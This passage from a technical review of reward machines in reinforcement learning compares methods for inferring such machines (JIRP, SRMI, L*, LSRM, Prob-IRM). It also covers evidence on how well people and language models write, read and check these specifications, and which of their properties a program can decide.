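In these runs, Lin and Zhang multiplied their algorithm's exploration bonus by 0.001, because the theoretical size led to far too much exploration. They tuned every algorithm the same way, choosing from six values each, and the standard rival also did best at 0.001. This was the smallest value tried for both, so an even smaller one might have done better. With so small a bonus, the proof that the learner's estimates stay above the true values no longer holds, and neither does the regret guarantee. The experiments support the idea of pooling visits across machine states, but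 they do not test the regret bound.

### What a correct machine leaves untested

In all these studies, the researchers wrote the machine that supplies the learner's reward. They score the final policy with the same reward, so a mistake in the machine would not show up in the score. If Krug and Neider had placed one room's boundary a cell too far to the left, the agent would have learned to stop at the wrong place and still scored 1. The studies measure sample efficiency given a correct specification and leave out the work of writing it. Lin and Zhang's learner, for instance, is given the exact probability, one in five, that the item is unavailable.

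Labels raise a similar problem, which gets worse as machines gain memory. No study in the table adds errors to the labels. Suppose a detector misreads one move in a hundred in the treasure maze. A path of 20 moves out and 20 back needs 40 correct readings, and all 40 are correct only about two times in three. A single wrong symbol on the stack makes the machine require a path the agent did not take. The office task needs only two events for success, so at the same error rate both would be read correctly about 98% of the time. An ordinary machine unrolled from the maze task would be affected just as much, since it tracks the same history. The extensions make it easier to specify tasks with long histories, in which errors accumulate.

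The environments are also small. The largest tabular ones have 400 or 500 states, and the continuous ones are balls in an arena, a car between two hills and a simulated robot in two dimensions. A researcher can write an exact labelling function for these environments in a few lines. The results do not show how the methods would behave if the labels came from camera images, for example to detect whether a box has gone, or if the agent's own errors changed the detector's input.

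### How much of the memory the learner should see

In the grid experiments, the learner that saw the least of the machine's memory usually did best. Learners that saw only the top stack symbol did better than learners that saw the full stack in the letter grid and the mazes. QCoRM, which keeps nine tables, one per objective, did better than a learner with a separate table for each set of remaining boxes. The size bounds predict this pattern for Q-learning without shared experience.

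Lin and Zhang's bound implies, however, that a large memory mainly adds computation for a learner that pools its experience across configurations, as with unrolled counters. The letter grid results are consistent with this, since the counter learner with counterfactual updates solved the task even though it saw the exact count. A restricted view reduces both the samples and the computation needed, provided that the hidden part does not matter.

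How much of the stack the agent sees does sometimes matter. Varricchione and colleagues trained five agents for 500 episodes on the task of ordering soap for paint stains, letting the first see one stack symbol, the second two, and so on. Rewards rose with every extra symbol, and only the agent that could see the whole stack always ordered the right amount. Showing the whole stack added few states in this task, because a stack of at most five identical symbols has few possible contents.

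In DeliverWorld, the hierarchical agent that saw two symbols converged faster than the one that saw one when training had eight deliveries. With only four deliveries, the second symbol no longer helped. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that the second symbol let the agent plan ahead, because there may be several shopping malls and the best one to visit depends on where the next delivery goes. They suggest that the shorter episodes with four deliveries left the larger table with too little data. The best view therefore depends on the amount of training as well as on the task. A designer who cannot work out the best view by reasoning about the task can train agents with several views and compare them.

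## Experiments in which the learner infers the machine

Every study in the previous section gave the learner a prewritten machine. When nobody can write one, the learner has to infer it from the labels and rewards it observes. Most methods train the agent on a guessed machine and search for a replacement when an observed reward contradicts the guess. This search is hard even for ordinary machines, and some extensions make it easier while others make it harder.

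### The basic loop

Xu and colleagues' method, JIRP ("joint inference of reward machines and policies"), trains the agent on a guessed machine, with one Q-table per machine state and the usual counterfactual updates. Each episode produces a trace, which pairs the sequence of labels with the sequence of rewards. If the guessed machine outputs different rewards for those labels, JIRP stores the trace as a counterexample. It then looks for the smallest machine that is consistent with all the stored counterexamples, resets the Q-tables and continues.

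In the office task without decorations, suppose the first guess has one state and always outputs 0. The agent happens to pass through the coffee cell on its way to the office and earns 1, which contradicts the guess. One state can still explain this trace by outputting 1 for "office" and 0 for everything else. An agent trained on that machine goes straight to the office and earns nothing. A single state cannot output both 1 and 0 for the same label, so the next machine needs two states. It may be the correct machine, which records whether the agent has picked up coffee, or a wrong one that fits by accident, for example by tracking whether the number of steps is odd or even. Later episodes will contradict a wrong machine.

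JIRP looks for the smallest machine because a large one can fit the traces by memorising them. Deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits a given set of traces is NP-complete, so no known algorithm always does it in polynomial time. The usual method translates the question into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when such a machine exists. A solver then tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a solution.

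Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy if episodes last at least 2^(m+1) × (n + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and n the number of machine states. Episodes of this length are long enough to expose any difference between two machines, even if the machines agree on all short episodes. For a 9 by 12 office grid and a machine with four states, the condition requires about 3 × 10³³ steps per episode. The experiments used 1,000, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

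The solver did not scale to large problems, so the experiments also replaced it with a faster method that merges states. It starts from a tree with one state for every distinct beginning of a trace, then merges pairs of states as long as the result still fits every trace. This takes polynomial time, but the machine may not be the smallest, and the convergence proof no longer applies.

JIRP still worked well in ten runs on each set of tasks. In a driving task, a car had to stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and never stop on priority roads. JIRP converged within 100,000 steps, while a Q-learner with one extra bit per event and a hierarchical learner stayed near zero reward for up to two million. A bit that records whether the car has ever stopped doesn't show whether it stopped in the right places. The machine that JIRP inferred differed from the true one but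 gave the same rewards on every label sequence the car could produce. JIRP converged within 150,000 steps on the office tasks and within 400,000 on the crafting tasks, while the other two learners reached only 50 to 60% of the best reward in longer runs.

### Random rewards

JIRP fails when rewards vary by chance. An ordinary machine outputs one number for each pair of state and label, so it cannot fit two episodes with the same labels and different rewards. It can fit noisy episodes with different labels, but only with many extra states. For example, it needs at least 100 states to fit a hundred coffee deliveries with a hundred different tips.

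Corazza and colleagues propose stochastic reward machine inference (SRMI), which requires the learner to know a bound ε on the noise. The bound is half the width of the widest reward distribution, and might come from a sensor's stated measurement error. A trace is consistent with a machine if every observed reward lies within ε of the machine's mean reward for that step.

Suppose tips make the reward for a delivery uniform between 0.75 and 1.25, so ε = 0.25, and the first delivery earns 1.2. Any mean from 0.95 to 1.45 is consistent with this reward. Suppose the solver picks 1.4. If the next delivery earns 0.9, it contradicts the machine, because 0.9 is more than 0.25 away from 1.4. SRMI first checks whether changing the means would be enough. In this case it is, because any mean from 0.95 to 1.15 is consistent with both deliveries, so the states and transitions can stay the same. If the agent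 later enters the office without coffee and earns 0, the machine needs a new structure, because no single mean is within 0.25 of both 0 and 1.2.

To find one, SRMI gives a solver a set of constraints for a machine with one state, then two, and so on until the constraints have a solution. They require the machine to start in its initial state, to have exactly one successor for each state and label, and to follow those successors along every stored trace. The remaining constraint deals with rewards. For every stored history λ followed by a label ℓ and a reward r, and for every state v,

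x(λ, v) → |o(v, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε

Here x(λ, v) is true if the machine is in state v after reading λ, and o(v, ℓ) is its mean reward for reading ℓ in v. With ε = 0, the constraint describes an ordinary machine.

Many means can satisfy these constraints, and some are badly wrong. In an example by Corazza and colleagues, one label earns between 0 and 1 and another between 10 and 100, so ε = 45. Any mean from −44 to 45 then agrees with every reward for the first label. SRMI therefore recalculates the means after each change. It runs the new machine over all recorded traces that agree with it and takes the midpoint between the largest and smallest rewards for each pair of state and label.

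The midpoint always stays within ε of every collected reward, but the average might not. For example, if three tips bring the reward to 1.24 and one brings it to 0.76, the average is 1.12, which is 0.36 from the lowest reward. The midpoint is a poor estimate of the mean for lopsided distributions, so SRMI keeps a second copy of the machine that uses averages, and it trains the agent on that copy.

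The pseudocode resets the Q-tables after every counterexample, even one that shifts a mean only slightly. Such counterexamples become rarer as the estimated midpoint of the widest distribution improves, but they never stop, because the estimate is never exactly right and an extreme reward will eventually reveal the error. The claim that the policy converges therefore strictly requires a version that keeps its Q-tables after small corrections.

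### When noise hides the task

Corazza and colleagues prove that SRMI converges to a machine with the correct mean rewards, provided that any two of the task's reward distributions that fit inside one interval of width 2ε have the same mean. This condition ensures that noise doesn't hide the differences between rewards. Uniform distributions on [0.1, 0.9] and [0, 1] meet it because both have mean 0.5. Uniform distributions on [0.1, 0.2] and [0, 1] violate it because, with ε = 0.5, both fit inside [0, 1] but their means are 0.15 and 0.5.

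Suppose an agent that reaches the office gets a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 without coffee and between 0 and 1 with it. A one-state machine with a mean reward of 0.5 for "office" is consistent with every possible reward, so the smallest consistent machine ignores the coffee, and the agent learns to skip it.

Because ε applies to the whole task, one noisy reward can also hide differences between rewards that have no noise. If the reward at the office is exactly 0 without coffee and exactly 1 with it, but some unrelated event gives a reward anywhere from 0 to 2, then ε = 1 and the learner again infers a machine that does not keep track of the coffee. If the user sets ε too low, the machines start growing again. Corazza and colleagues are convinced that a large class of practical problems meets the condition.

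Each method ran ten times on two tasks. In Mining, the ore-selling task, SRMI reached the optimal policy sooner than a baseline that replayed each counterexample's trajectory 20 times, averaged the rewards and then inferred an ordinary reward machine. JIRP inferred larger and larger machines until it timed out.

Harvest is a farming cycle in which the agent has to plant, water, harvest and sell in order, and the reward depends on whether conditions are good, medium or bad at harvest time. Its labels record the complete step, so the baseline can only average rewards over identical trajectories. The baseline needed five samples of each trajectory but got stuck collecting them. If each of ten steps had three equally likely outcomes, for example, a given trajectory would occur about once in 59,000 attempts. SRMI learned the optimal policy, and JIRP timed out again.

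When Corazza and colleagues removed the noise from the two tasks, all three methods did equally well. SRMI also did much better than a deep Q-network that received the last 200 labels, and than a hierarchical learner that knew the true machine's structure. They do not report the sizes of the inferred machines or the solver's running times, so the experiments show that SRMI copes with noise but not how large a task it could handle.

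### Asking for particular histories

JIRP and SRMI learn from whatever traces the agent produces. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) instead selects which sequences to query. It assumes a teacher who can give the correct output for any sequence and check a proposed automaton, returning a counterexample if the automaton is wrong. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) applied this kind of active learning to ordinary reward machines. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) extended it to random transitions.

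L* keeps a table whose rows are histories and whose columns are possible continuations. In the office task, the row for "nothing yet" has a 0 in the column "office", and the row for "coffee" has a 1. The rows differ, so the two histories must lead to different machine states. If the coffee is weak one time in ten, the same history and continuation can earn different rewards. Velasquez and colleagues therefore store in each cell how often each reward occurred, and use a statistical test to compare rows. If a reward occurred f times out of N in one cell and f′ times out of N′ in another, the cells differ when

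|f/N − f′/N′| > √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√N + 1/√N′)

where α = 1/M³ and M is the total number of samples so far. Two rows count as the same state until some pair of cells passes this test.

With 1,000 samples in total, the test needs about 53 per cell to distinguish a delivery that succeeds 90% of the time from one that never does. With 20,000 in total, it needs about 6,100 per cell to distinguish success rates of 90% and 80%. A learner with little data therefore merges similar histories and produces a smaller, approximate machine. Velasquez and colleagues see this as an advantage, because learning an exact machine can take a lot of data.

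Reinforcement learning has no teacher to answer queries, so the agent has to produce each sequence itself. For each query, the algorithm builds a small reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent produces the next label in the query. For the query "coffee, then office", it trains the agent to go to the coffee cell and then to the office, and records the rewards the environment gives along the way. Ordinary training episodes replace the teacher's check of the whole machine, since they produce histories that the table doesn't yet cover.

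Each query is thus a separate learning problem, and there can be many queries because three events give eight possible labels and the table must also cover each history extended by each label. Some queries are impossible, such as one that requires coffee and office in the same step when the two are in different cells. The agent keeps trying these until it reaches a preset limit, and the finished machine sends transitions with too few samples to a failure state.

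The test in the paper's main text avoids this difficulty. Velasquez and colleagues ran a fixed optimal policy for 10,000 episodes on the weak-coffee task and built a machine from the resulting traces, in which delivery doesn't always earn the reward. With that many episodes, the standard error of an estimated 90% success rate is 0.3 percentage points. But the policy never stepped on a decoration, so the machine has no transition for that event. The test shows that the table can recover random behaviour along one path, but it doesn't measure how much training the queries take when the learner must also find the task. The version of this method that Dohmen and colleagues published inferred the "has coffee" machine described earlier.

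### Guards over the raw state

Krug and Neider call their inference algorithm for symbolic reward machines LSRM. It uses the same loop as JIRP and starts from a machine with one state and one self-loop.

In the version that starts from the user's list of guards, the solver chooses the states, transitions and rewards. Before the search, the algorithm checks which pairs of guards can hold at the same time, so that the solver never gives one state two overlapping guards.

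In the template version, the solver also has to find the thresholds. The experiments used a "box" template, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, and the solver could also choose its negation. The user fixes the number of guards per state. With three states, four guards per state and two coordinates, the solver has to find 48 thresholds in addition to the structure of the machine.

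Templates also make it harder to keep the machine deterministic, because the thresholds are unknown and the algorithm can't check in advance which boxes overlap. The direct solution is to add a condition for every possible environment state, but Krug and Neider expected this to slow the solver badly. They instead define each guard as "inside this box and outside all the other boxes of the same machine state", so no two of a state's guards can hold at once, whatever the thresholds are. After the solver finishes, the algorithm adds a self-loop with reward 0 for any inputs that no guard covers.

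In the discrete office, both versions reached the best possible score. In the continuous office and the modified Mountain Car, they scored well but below the optimum, which Krug and Neider expected because neural networks had replaced the Q-tables. Krug and Neider also compared the inferred machines with the true one for the task of visiting three rooms in order. When the user supplied the formulas, the inferred machine had three states and the true one had four. The episode ends with the last reward, so the learner gets no data on how a fourth state would behave, and the two machines give the same rewards on every trajectory that can occur.

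With templates, the learned guards differed from the true ones even in the discrete office. Positions there are whole numbers, so "x ≥ 6.3" and "x ≥ 7" select the same cells and experience can't distinguish them. The difference matters more in a continuous office, where the data only place a room's edge somewhere between the nearest observed points on either side. Each new step into that gap can contradict the machine and start another search, and no finite number of steps determines the edge exactly.

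Zhou and Li's method is at the other extreme, since it only fills in reward values that the user left blank. It chooses the values that best separate expert demonstrations from other behaviour. Because it never searches over machine structures, it avoids the hardest part of the problem but can't add a stage that the user forgot.

### Guards over objects and calls to other machines

First-order guards and calls to other machines make the inferred machine smaller, and each has succeeded where inference of an ordinary machine failed. *FORM* uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples, and it learned machines for tasks on which existing methods for ordinary machines failed. This is plausible because a first-order machine can be much smaller, as in the task with six yellow checkpoints. According to Krug and Neider, the evidence comes only from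 small, discrete environments.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues infer hierarchies with a curriculum of tasks ordered from easy to hard. Training starts with tasks whose machines make no calls, such as making paper. When the agent does well enough on one level, training adds tasks from the next level, whose machines can call the ones already learned. The method learned hierarchies in some cases where it couldn't learn the equivalent flat machine. But someone has to provide the easier tasks and sort them by level, and this ordering already contains much of the information about how the hard task divides into parts.

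### Labels that are sometimes wrong

All the methods so far assume correct labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, published in October 2026, presents Prob-IRM, which instead infers ordinary machines from unreliable event detectors.

A detector that is usually right can still give many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose coffee is in two of 108 cells, and a detector is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is there. If it signals coffee, the probability that the agent has found some is only 65%, because of false alarms in the other 106 cells. Prob-IRM therefore records a probability for each event at each step. To infer a machine, it draws ten possible error-free traces from each noisy one and passes them to ILASP, a logic-based learning system. ILASP looks for the machine that minimises the sum of its size and a penalty for each trace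 it fails to explain. The penalty is larger for traces that appear often in the samples.

During training, the agent tracks a probability for each machine state and passes these probabilities to its policy. At the end of an episode, the algorithm compares them with the actual outcome, which it assumes the agent knows for certain. It looks for a new machine when the average error passes a threshold equivalent to giving the true outcome a probability of about 55%. It keeps the new machine only if its cost is lower than the old one's.

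Prob-IRM can't start with one state and add more as needed, the way JIRP and SRMI do. Its search can ignore traces for a penalty, so it would treat traces that don't fit a small machine as noise and stop adding states too early. The user instead sets a maximum number of states. The experiments allowed up to ten states and at most one edge from any state to another.

The main experiments added noise only to the detector for the first event the task requires, or to two detectors when the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order. A positive signal from a noisy detector was correct 90% or 80% of the time. On the office tasks, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, although it took longer to converge. It did worse only on a task of visiting four places in order with 80% detectors, where one difficult random seed lowered the average. Prob-IRM also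 solved all three tasks in an arena of moving balls at every noise level. A recurrent network without a machine never solved the office tasks reliably. An earlier inference method that treats its labels as certain did well without noise on all the office tasks and two of the three ball tasks, but did much worse with noise.

With 80% detectors, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, somewhat worse with four, and mostly failed with five. A sampled trace of a success is complete only if it includes every required event. If each event is included with probability 0.8, about half the samples are complete for three events and a third for five.

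In one test, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. All the detectors for the coffee task were noisy, so false signals slowly raised the handwritten machine's estimated probability that the agent had finished, and some episodes ended too early. In the inferred machine, this probability rose more slowly. When the detectors were simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, both agents fell short of the optimum, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse.

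One known weakness of the method is that an agent that stays in one cell treats each repeated signal as new evidence. Three identical coffee signals raise its belief from 65% to 96%, although the repeats add no information. Another weakness is that the penalties can make the method switch back and forth between machines. Suppose a task accepts either of two places, A and B, an extra edge adds a penalty of 6, and the two kinds of trace share a total penalty of 10. When both kinds are equally common, ignoring one adds a penalty of only 5, so the method leaves out the edge. The preferred machine then changes between "A only" and "B only" as the proportions shift. The paper argues that such cycles are unlikely in practice, partly because each switch needs more new traces than the last.

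The remaining weakness affects every method that looks for the smallest machine. If the task is to bring coffee to an office, and the office door opens only for an agent carrying coffee, every trace that reaches the office includes the coffee. The smallest machine therefore checks only whether the agent reaches the office. This is correct for that building, but in one without the door the machine would also reward an agent that arrives without coffee.

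### What each method must know in advance

No method in this group starts from nothing. The table lists what the user has to supply besides the environment and its rewards.

| Method | What it infers | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| JIRP (Xu and colleagues) | states, transitions, fixed rewards | labels |
| SRMI (Corazza and colleagues) | states, transitions, mean rewards | labels and a bound on the noise |
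| L* with random transitions (Velasquez and colleagues) | states, transition probabilities, rewards | labels and sample limits |
| LSRM, given formulas (Krug and Neider) | states, transitions, rewards | a list of possible guards |
| LSRM, templates (Krug and Neider) | states, transitions, rewards, thresholds | the form of the guards and their number per state |
| Filling in blanks (Zhou and Li) | reward values | the machine's structure and expert demonstrations |
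| *FORM* | states and first-order guards | labels that list objects and their properties |
| Curriculum (Furelos-Blanco and colleagues) | a set of machines that call each other | labels and easier tasks, sorted by level |
| Prob-IRM (*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*) | states and transitions | detector accuracy, a maximum number of states and certain knowledge of success or failure |

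LSRM with templates needs the least knowledge of the task, provided that the templates can express the true guards.

The machines in these experiments were small. LSRM's machines for the three-room task had three states, and Prob-IRM's could have at most ten. By comparison, the unrolled counters and unordered subtasks in earlier sections need dozens to thousands of states.

The Prob-IRM paper gives the most detailed figures on solver time. On the simplest office task, the solver took less than 0.01% of the running time. For the four-place sequence, its average share rose from 0.2% with perfect detectors to 27% with 80% detectors, and reached 75% in the worst run. Each search had a one-hour limit. In the hardest ball task, the method that treats its labels as correct failed even without noise, because the training setup gave it a large batch of conflicting traces at once and its solver timed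 out.

### How the extensions change the search

A machine with n states and m labels has n^(nm) possible transition tables. Three events give eight labels, so there are about 280 billion tables for three states and 2 × 10¹⁹ for four. Solvers don't try the tables one by one, but this growth shows why one extra state can make inference much harder, and why an extension that removes states helps.

Of the extensions, random rewards most clearly help inference. A stochastic reward machine has the same possible transition tables as an ordinary machine of the same size, and SRMI changes only the constraint on the rewards. The stochastic machine also doesn't need the extra states that an ordinary machine uses to explain noise. It is therefore much easier to infer on noisy tasks, where JIRP, which infers ordinary machines, timed out.

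Calls divide one large search into several smaller ones. The flat machine for the book task has eight states and, counting only the four single-event labels, about 8 × 10²⁸ possible tables. The Paper and Leather machines have three states and 531,441 possible tables each. The root has five states, and each of its transitions can call Paper, Leather or neither, which gives about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. The choice of calls makes this search much larger than for an ordinary five-state machine, but still far smaller than for the flat machine.

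First-order guards reduce the number of transitions but increase the number of possible guards. A task with six yellow checkpoints, two blue ones and a goal has nine named objects. If a guard can require, forbid or ignore each of them, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible guards. Adding "all" and "some" statements for each colour brings the total to 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. The learner must then choose three guards from 1.6 million, which is a much smaller problem than choosing the ordinary machine's 195 from 19,683. For a task with one checkpoint of each colour, quantifiers would only make the search larger.

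Arithmetic templates save no states and add unknown thresholds to the search. In return, nobody has to write a labelling function.

The Prob-IRM paper also surveys methods for inferring reward machines, none of which infers counters or a stack. On the task "A some number of times, then B, then C the same number of times", JIRP would infer an ordinary machine that is correct only for the run lengths in its data. With enough data on runs of up to ten A's, that machine would need 21 non-terminal states. A run of eleven A's would contradict it, and the next machine would need 23.

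A method that searched for a counter directly might do much better. If a counter can change by at most 1 per step, an automaton with two non-terminal states and one counter has about 280 billion possible transition tables for this task, not counting silent moves, compared with about 4 × 10⁸⁴ for an ordinary machine with 21 non-terminal states. With a counter, the rule for ten A's would also hold for eleven, so longer runs would no longer force the learner to start again. But the learner never sees the counter, so it has to work out from the rewards alone which labels change the counter and when its value matters.

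## Evidence on writing, reading and checking the machines

Someone has to find out whether a reward machine rewards the intended behaviour, whether a designer wrote it or a learner inferred it. Papers often call reward machines interpretable without elaborating, but the word covers three abilities that need separate evidence: writing a machine that expresses the intended task, predicting what a given machine will reward, and checking its properties with a program. An extension can help with one and harm another. For example, two counters make some machines much shorter to write, but no general method can check every machine that has them.

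### Writing a machine by hand

For the office mail task, in which the agent makes one coffee per item of mail, Bester and colleagues drew a counting automaton that has three non-terminal states however much mail there is. The equivalent ordinary machines have 76 states for at most ten items and 1,376 for at most fifty. They generated the ordinary machines with a program, using a template that takes the mail limit as a parameter, and remark that such machines are hard to specify and verify.

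This shows that people don't want to draw a machine with 76 states, but it is weaker evidence that counters make writing easier, because the template is also short and its author has to get it right only once. A fairer test would ask people to write both the counting automaton and the template, and count the mistakes in each.

Levina and colleagues call modelling 2ᴺ states by hand "tedious and error-prone", so the user of their numeric machine writes two states and an algorithm generates the machine that the learner uses. The user has to trust this translation, which relies on facts missing from the two-state diagram, such as the list of boxes and the assumption that the agent may collect them in any order. If the agent had to collect the boxes in a fixed order, the generated machine would still reward every order.

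Most extensions shorten the written machine in a similar way. The table compares non-terminal states for tasks from earlier sections.

| Task | Extension | States to write | States in an ordinary machine | Where the extended machine keeps the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A up to 10 times, B, then as many C's | one counter | 2 | 21 | the counter |
| Up to 10 items of mail | two counters | 3 | 76 | the counters |
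| Ten boxes in any order | numeric guards | 2 | 2,046 | the environment's count and a list of boxes |
| Six yellow checkpoints, a blue one, the goal | first-order guards | 3 | 65 | a buffer of past labels |
| "a, then b" 512 times | calls | 20 | 1,024 | the call stack |
| Retrace a path of up to 20 moves | stack | 2 | up to 2.9 trillion | the stack |
| Three rooms in order | arithmetic guards | 3 | 3 | the thresholds in the guards |

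No published study seems to measure how often people make mistakes when they write reward machines. The nearest evidence concerns linear temporal logic, which tools can translate into reward machines. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked people to turn short English sentences into formulas. The 57 students on a logic course got 47% of their answers wrong, as did 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. The 29 researchers who already knew the logic got 28% wrong.

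The most common mistake was to leave out "always". In this logic, the formula "not decoration" on its own constrains only the first step, so an agent could break every vase from the second step on. This mistake can't happen in a reward machine, because a guard applies at every step the machine spends in a state. But the designer has to repeat the decoration guard in each state, and can forget one.

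Automatic feedback helps students build ordinary finite automata. *How Can Automatic Feedback Help Students Construct Automata?* (D'Antoni, Kini and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 377 students on two introductory courses. When a student's automaton was wrong, the program either said only that it was wrong, gave a string that the automaton handled incorrectly, or gave a hint about the mistake. Students who received strings or hints solved problems faster and kept going longer on optional ones than students who were told only right or wrong. Strings and hints did about equally well overall, but strings helped more with simple slips and hints helped more with conceptual errors, since a student given a string may fix only that case and leave the underlying mistake in place. Such a program has to compare the student's automaton with a correct one, which is possible for finite automata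 but not for every extended machine.

### Machines written by language models

Bester and colleagues also used ChatGPT, in late 2023, to specify the task of delivering exactly one item of mail without breaking a decoration. They first asked for a formal language describing the right sequences of events, then for an automaton that recognises it. ChatGPT returned a plain finite automaton with a start state, a "mail collected" state, a "mail delivered" state and a trap for every other sequence. The task needs no counting, so the exercise doesn't show that a language model could write a counting automaton.

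How well ChatGPT's answer fits the task also depends on what the labels mean. The prompt defined the event P as "an item has been delivered to the person", but in the paper's drawing of the finished automaton, events hold when the agent encounters a symbol on the map. Under the second definition, ChatGPT's transitions would fail an agent that walks past an employee on its way to the mail room, even though the task allows this.

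Later systems automate more of the work. *ARM-FM* (2025) gives a foundation model a description of the task and an image of the environment, and the model writes a finite reward machine with intermediate rewards for subgoals such as collecting keys. *ARM-FM* also attaches a language description to each machine state, so a policy can reuse skills between tasks whose states have similar descriptions. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* also turns language into ordinary reward machines, but learns the labelling function from trajectories labelled by people.

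Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, measured how often Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, generates a correct machine. They tested it on 12 tasks in three environments, with ten runs per task. The model first proposed the events, then wrote a machine over them. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine gave the same rewards as an expert's machine on every sequence of labels. The other six machines were malformed. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 machines were correct.

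Malformed machines are less worrying because a program can detect them and request another. A well-formed machine that rewards the wrong thing would be harder to notice. This test produced none, but its tasks were precise. One command, for example, was to go to a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one, which leaves the model little to interpret. A vaguer request, such as "keep the office tidy", has no single reference machine to compare against.

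Parac and Ardon trained their agents with the expert's events and machines instead of those the model generated, so the agents' success rates don't reflect errors in the generated machines. Mistakes in labelling images did affect the agents. On a task that required closing a drawer and a window and locking both, the agent succeeded 53% of the time with labels from a vision model and 97% with correct labels.

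None of these three systems writes machines with counters, stacks or arithmetic guards. Parac and Ardon say their machines cannot express counting, and they plan to try hierarchies of machines next.

### Reading a machine

*FORM* describes reward machines as interpretable, as do Parac and Ardon, and Krug and Neider write that a learned machine gives its user a step-by-step explanation of the task. These are authors' remarks about their own machines. There seems to be no published study in which other people had to work out what an ordinary or extended reward machine rewards.

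Research on temporal logic suggests caution in assuming that people can interpret formal specifications. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. None of the 25 papers they found had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. They then tested it on 62 participants, some of them recruited from formal methods research groups.

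Each participant judged 30 cases from a grid version of capture the flag. In each case, they saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, and chose one of three answers: every plan that met the specification would win the game for the blue team ("valid"), no plan could meet it, or some plan could meet it and still lose. Participants averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30, or 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

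Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. For a reward designer, the equivalent mistake is approving a machine that also rewards something unwanted. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who rated themselves familiar were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

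Siu and colleagues showed participants each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Specification length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, did not significantly predict accuracy either, although longer specifications tended to produce slightly more errors.

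People do better on simpler reading tasks. When Greenman and colleagues asked the same three groups to translate short formulas into English, 23%, 15% and 24% of the answers were wrong, about half each group's error rate when writing formulas. Many participants misread "until". The formula "red until green" requires green to come on eventually, but half of the first group and 9 of the 11 later students thought red could stay on forever.

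Evidence is mixed on whether nesting makes diagrams easier to understand. *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments on software diagrams in which one state can contain a smaller diagram. These diagrams resemble machines that call each other. Early results from this group suggested that nesting helps, but a later study with practitioners did not confirm it.

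None of these results transfers directly to reward machines. A machine's diagram shows the order of the stages, which a formula does not, and this may well help readers. But the results do not support using the number of states to measure how well people understand a machine.

### How a small machine can hide a mistake

The four-row counting automaton for "A some number of times, then B, then C the same number of times" does not change its counter when it reads B. If a designer mistakenly makes it subtract 1 there, the diagram still has the same two states and the same arrows.

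| History | Total reward, correct automaton | Total reward, altered automaton |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |
| A, A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| A, A, B, C, C | 1 | 1 |

After one A the counter is 1, and the B now lowers it to 0, so the silent move ends the task and gives the reward before the agent has seen any C. In longer runs, the agent can skip one C. To notice this, a reader has to pick a counter value and follow it through the arrows. In the 21-state ordinary machine, the same mistake would appear as an arrow from "one A seen" to the end with a reward of 1, which a reader can spot without any arithmetic. That machine has far more arrows, but each one is easier to interpret.

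Bester and colleagues' explanation of the correct automaton contains a slip. The reward on the arrow for B is 0 in the label but 1 in the accompanying text. Each arrow carries a condition, a test on the counter, a change to the counter and a reward, so it is easy to misread one of them.

Other kinds of memory and guard also make machines hard to read. With a stack, the next transition can depend on a symbol that the machine stored hundreds of steps earlier. In the machines that Krug and Neider's algorithm infers from templates, each guard means "inside this box and outside all the other boxes of the same state", so a reader has to look at every box in a state to know when any one of its transitions applies.

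### What a program can check

The two most important questions when checking a machine are whether a given reward can ever occur and whether two machines give the same rewards on every label sequence. A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. The table assumes machines with deterministic transitions that output finitely many fixed rewards.

| Machine | Can this reward ever occur? | Do two machines always agree? |
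|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | decidable, quickly | decidable, quickly |
| One stack | decidable, quickly | decidable, but with no practical bound on time |
| Two or more counters | undecidable | undecidable |
| Counters, limited episode length, no silent moves | decidable by unrolling | decidable by unrolling |
| Linear arithmetic guards, no stored numbers | decidable with a solver | decidable with a solver |

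For ordinary reward machines, a program can find out whether a reward can occur by following the arrows from the initial state. To compare two machines, it starts both in their initial states and checks that they give the same reward for each label, then repeats this for every new pair of states it reaches. If the rewards ever differ, the labels that led to the difference form a counterexample. Edward Moore's work in 1956 implies that if two machines with m and n states differ at all, they differ on some history of at most m + n − 1 labels. Two versions of the three-state office machine therefore agree everywhere if they agree on all histories of five labels. John Hopcroft and Richard Karp published a method in 1971 that needs fewer than m + n merges of states, so even machines with millions of states can be compared.

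A pushdown machine has one stack, which can have infinitely many possible contents, but J. Richard Büchi proved in 1964 that a finite automaton can describe all the contents the machine can reach. A program can therefore decide whether a reward ever occurs without listing them. It fills in a table with one entry for each combination of a state p, a stack symbol X and a state q. The entry records whether the machine can start in p with X on top and arrive in q just after removing X. The program gets the first entries from single transitions, then combines entries to find more until nothing changes. For the treasure maze, with three states including the end and five stack symbols, the table has 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 entries. A learner that sees the full stack needs values for up to 1.47 trillion possible stack contents, so checking this machine is far easier than learning with it.

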